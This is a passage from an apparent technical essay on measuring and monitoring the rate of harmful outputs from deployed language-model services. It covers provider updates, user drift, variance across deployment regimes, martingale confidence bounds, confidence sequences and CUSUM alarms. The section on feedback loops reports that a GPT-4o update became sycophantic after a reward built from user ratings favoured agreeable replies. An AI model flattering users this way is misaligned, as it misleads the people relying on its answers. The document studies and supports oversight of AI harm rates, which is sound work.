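Anthropic reported on the quality of replies, not on harm. If misrouted requests had been ten times as likely to produce a harmful reply, the overall rate would have risen by 7% at first and reached 2.4 times the normal rate in the worst hour. A user stuck on the wrong server would have faced ten times the normal rate throughout. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and the company's evaluations did not capture the decline that users were reporting. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes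 that the faults went undetected for weeks.

In a similar case from 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three product changes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the changes produced this sequence.

| Period in 2026 | Condition of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High reasoning effort by default |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium effort by default |
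| 26 March to 7 April | Medium effort, and a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| 7 to 10 April | High effort, with the same bug |
| 10 to 16 April | High effort |
| 16 to 20 April | High effort, with an instruction to keep replies short |
| After 20 April | High effort |

In all, the service changed six times in 47 days. None of the changes affected Anthropic's API, which programmers use to reach the model directly, so a tester using the API would have missed them all. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

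Providers do not intend every change to a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

Smaller fluctuations may occur without any announced change. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, sent one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. They attributed about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles. The amplitudes they list imply about half that share. A cycle with amplitude $A$ has variance $A^2/2$, so their six cycles, with amplitudes of about 0.015 each, have a total variance of about 0.0007. Random differences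 between answers alone give the ten-answer averages a variance of about 0.0068. *GardenBench* (2026), which tests models daily, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places from day to day in August 2026, but this can happen by chance when two models have similar ability.

### Changes in users and their requests

The rate of harm can also change while the model and its software stay the same, because it is an average over the prefixes that people send. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. It gives no figures, but even a small shift in use can raise the rate substantially. In the earlier comparison of two models, model A produced 4.1 harmful replies per 100,000 turns when skilled attacks made up 0.1% of turns. If attacks rose to 0.3%, it would produce about 10.

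Williams and colleagues list other causes of such shifts, including world events, seasons and new tools connected to the service. A change in privacy settings can also change which conversations a company may sample, so the measured rate can move even if the true rate does not. Monitoring for technical errors misses all of these changes because the server records a harmful reply as a successful request. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes this point about silent updates by providers and drift in users' inputs, and recommends monitoring the distribution of outputs instead.

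### People who adapt to what the model did

Users' reactions to earlier replies also helped to shape the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had added a training reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

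In such a feedback loop, the next reply depends on the history of the whole service, not only on the current conversation, so replaying old conversations can't reproduce the loop. Whether feedback shortens or prolongs a problem depends on the kind of harm. Complaints led Anthropic to restore Claude Code's higher default effort after five weeks. But users approve of flattery, so the same kind of feedback could prolong it.

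### How much rates move from week to week

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly misbehaviour rates varied within a single ChatGPT deployment with how much they changed between adjacent deployments. They excluded weeks with less than half the median sample size, and GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its time in use. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes that came with a new model were larger.

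The rate therefore varies within a deployment, but the comparison does not show that users caused the variation. The researchers warn that system prompt updates and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison. Chance also contributes, since the samples were small for rare events. The GPT-5.2 data come to about 27,000 conversations a week, so a misbehaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear 2.7 times a week on average. Even if that rate never changed, the worst of seven weeks would typically have five cases and the best week one or none.

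Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on past conversations sampled from long periods, to cover more situations and smooth out seasonal effects. They now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts.

### The part of the error that more samples cannot reduce

Here a regime is a condition of the whole service, such as a model version with a particular system prompt and mix of users. Suppose regimes have different rates $r_j$ and are drawn independently from a population in which the rates have variance $\sigma_B^2$. A tester divides $n$ samples equally among $k$ regimes.

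The variance formula from the section on measuring dependence applies here too, with regimes in place of prompts and $n/k$ samples from each:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{k}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_j(1-r_j)]}{n}.$$

More samples shrink only the second term. The first term arises because the observed regimes may be unusually good or bad, so it shrinks only when the tester observes more regimes.

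If a tester checks a million conversations, 333,333 from each of three regimes, and finds 15, 25 and 60 harmful ones, the rates are 4.5, 7.5 and 18 per 100,000, and the average is 10. If the conversations were all independent draws from one stable service, the exact 95% interval would be 8.1 to 12.2 per 100,000.

If each regime counts as one observation, the tester has three observations. Their standard deviation is 7.1 per 100,000, so the standard error of the average is $7.1/\sqrt3=4.1$ per 100,000. Assuming that regime rates are roughly normal, a 95% interval from three observations extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from below zero to 28 per 100,000.

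With sampling noise removed, the standard deviation between regimes is about 7 per 100,000. The next table gives the standard errors that this value implies for other designs, also per 100,000.

| Regimes observed | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples | 100 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Suppose a test samples one million conversations from three regimes, 333,333 from each. Two conversations in the same regime have a correlation of only about 0.00005, but with so many per regime, this inflates the variance of the estimated rate by a factor of about 17. The million conversations therefore give about as precise an estimate as 58,000 independent ones. A sample of 100,000 conversations spread over 30 regimes gives a more precise estimate than 100 million from three.

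Tschisgale and Wulff make the same argument in words: a larger sample that spans several regimes can still give an answer that depends on when the tester collected the sample. The formula is optimistic because it treats regimes as random draws from a fixed population. Developers deliberately modify one model version to make the next, and the next may be unlike any before it.

### What a test can still prove about the period it covered

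We can make a weaker claim, about the average risk over the period observed, without assuming mixing or a stable rate. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the $i$-th sampled output is harmful, given everything that happened before it. This probability may change at every step and depend on earlier outputs in any way. The average risk is the average of $p_1,\dots,p_n$. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, develop confidence limits for averages of this kind and note that their approach requires neither independence nor a common mean.

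Let $H_n$ be the number of harmful outputs among the first $n$. The difference between $H_n$ and $p_1+\dots+p_n$ is a martingale, which is a running total whose expected next change is zero whatever has happened so far. To get an upper limit on the risk, the tester fixes a number $\lambda>0$ before the test and considers

$$M_n=\exp\Big[(1-e^{-\lambda})\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-\lambda H_n\Big].$$

Write $c$ for $1-e^{-\lambda}$. An output with probability $p$ of harm multiplies $M$ by $e^{cp}$ if it is harmless and by $e^{cp}e^{-\lambda}$ if it is harmful, so the expected factor is $e^{cp}(1-cp)$. This is never more than 1. $M$ therefore starts at 1 and never grows on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative process of this kind has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$, just as a gambler in a fair game who starts with one pound has at most a 5% chance of ever holding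 twenty. Rearranging gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $n$ at once,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\;\le\;\frac{\lambda H_n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\,(1-e^{-\lambda})}.$$

If no output is harmful and $\lambda$ is very large, the right-hand side is approximately $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, which is the rule of three. A tester who samples 300,000 conversations as they occur and finds no harmful outputs can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the average risk over that period was below 1 in 100,000, even if the company changed the model every day.

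A very large $\lambda$ makes the limit useless after a single harmful output, so a tester who expects some harm needs a smaller value. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful conversations in a million, $\lambda=0.24$ gives an upper limit of 12.7 per 100,000. That limit applies only to the average rate over the three regimes observed and does not bound the rate in a fourth.

The average risk equals the service's average rate only if each sampled output is drawn at random from the traffic of its time and the grader is accurate. If the tester samples the same fraction of traffic every day, every conversation counts equally, but if the tester takes the same number of outputs every day, conversations on quiet days count for more. A sample taken only during office hours bounds the risk only for those hours.

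The inequality also holds along a single dependent run, but it then bounds only the risk during that run. Agent B from the section on dependence often completes 30,000 clean turns because it never drifts during them. Its average risk over those turns is low, although its long-run rate is 1 in 10,000.

### Limits that stay valid while the test continues

A confidence sequence is a series of limits that are all correct together with a stated probability. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of being correct only at one sample size fixed in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a tester can recalculate a confidence sequence continuously and decide when to stop based on the results, without increasing the error probability. In an earlier example, extending a failed zero-failure test raised the chance of passing a bad model from 5% to 7.6%. If the tester accepts the model only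 when the upper limit of a 95% confidence sequence falls below the claimed rate, the chance of passing a bad model is at most 5%, however often the test is extended.

For rare harm, the choice of confidence sequence matters a great deal. One simple formula from Howard and colleagues, applied to yes-or-no verdicts, gives a margin of

$$\pm\,0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

At a million samples and 95% confidence, that is 217 per 100,000, about twenty times the rate in the example. The formula is so wide because it allows for the largest variance that yes-or-no verdicts can have, which occurs when half of them are harmful. The limit based on $M_n$ is much tighter because it depends on the number of harmful outputs, which was small. But it never shrinks all the way to the observed rate, and with $\lambda=0.24$ it stays at least 12% above it. Howard and colleagues remove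 this gap with curved boundaries and give a version that adapts to the observed variance. They find that intervals valid at every sample size can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

### From the observed period to the next one

Any forecast needs an assumption about stability, which the tester should state as part of the claim. The tester could assume that the next period's average risk will be at most some multiple of the observed average. For example, the change in users' messages between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 altered rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. A tester who assumes that this limit will hold again, and that the model and its software won't change, would go from a bound of 1 in 100,000 to a forecast of at most 1 in 40,000.

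A tester can avoid choosing a multiple by assuming that the observed regimes and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. After $k$ regimes, the chance that the next has the highest rate so far is then at most $1/(k+1)$, which is 25% after three regimes and 5% after 19. This calculation assumes that the regimes' rates are known exactly, and it does not limit how much worse the next regime could be. The assumption about order fails if the company is steadily making its model more capable or users keep finding new attacks.

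### How long a tenfold rise goes unnoticed

Continued monitoring can replace part of the assumption that the rate is stable, but it detects changes only after a delay. The simplest monitor is a windowed rate, the fraction of harmful outputs in a recent stretch. Longer windows are less noisy but slower to reflect a change. If the true rate rises from 1 to 10 per 100,000, the 30-day average will be only 4 per 100,000 ten days later.

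The table shows how long it takes to detect this tenfold rise in a service with 2 million conversations a day. The tester grades a random sample each week and raises an alarm if the number of harmful conversations in the sample reaches a threshold. The last column shows how many more harmful conversations than normal the service produces before the alarm.

| Graded per week | Harmful conversations that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rise | Extra harmful conversations |
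|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.9 years | 10.5 weeks | 13,200 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4.1 years | 3.8 weeks | 4,800 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 5.2 years | 1 week | 1,300 |

Weekly counts waste some information, because two harmful conversations on either side of a weekend fall into different weeks. A CUSUM chart (Page, 1954) avoids this by keeping a running score. For the rise in the table, each harmful conversation adds 2.3 to the score (the logarithm of ten), and each graded conversation subtracts 0.00009. The score never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It takes about 25,600 harmless conversations to cancel the increase from one harmful one. A method that relies only on harmful outputs can't react until one appears among the graded conversations, which takes 10,000 conversations on average even at the higher rate.

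Changes by the provider can show up much sooner in ordinary outputs. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the reply's first token. They compared each set of 24 queries with the previous 24 and flagged only very large differences. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. It needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway supplied them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that needs only the output tokens. It looks for prompts whose replies are especially sensitive to small changes in the model.

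Such a monitor does not show whether the rate of harm changed, and because its prompt is fixed, it can't detect changes in users. The monitor can also miss faults that affect only some requests. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, 24 independent queries would have had an 82% chance of all reaching the right servers. Sticky routing could make this worse, because a monitor whose requests all go to the same server may never encounter the fault.

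### When a bound expires

A bound for the observed period still holds for that period, but testers should stop using it as a forecast when the conditions behind it change. They can list these conditions beforehand: the model version, system prompt, default settings, serving software, filters, product and main groups of users. In the cases above, a test of Claude through the API did not cover Claude Code, and a test of GPT-4o from the Saturday did not cover the instructions that OpenAI added on the Sunday. After its 2026 incident, Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to a more gradual release of changes that might reduce the model's ability.

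A complete claim could read: "From 1 to 14 June, at most 1 in 100,000 conversations in the consumer app contained a harmful output, with 95% confidence. This bound no longer applies if the model, system prompt or filters change. We grade 10,000 conversations a week and would notice a tenfold rise after about four weeks on average."

The claim also needs an expiry date, because an outside tester may never hear about a change. Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes gave details. If every endpoint changed at that average rate, 19% would change at least once within three months and 58% within a year. The rate ranged from zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, so the expiry date should depend on the provider.
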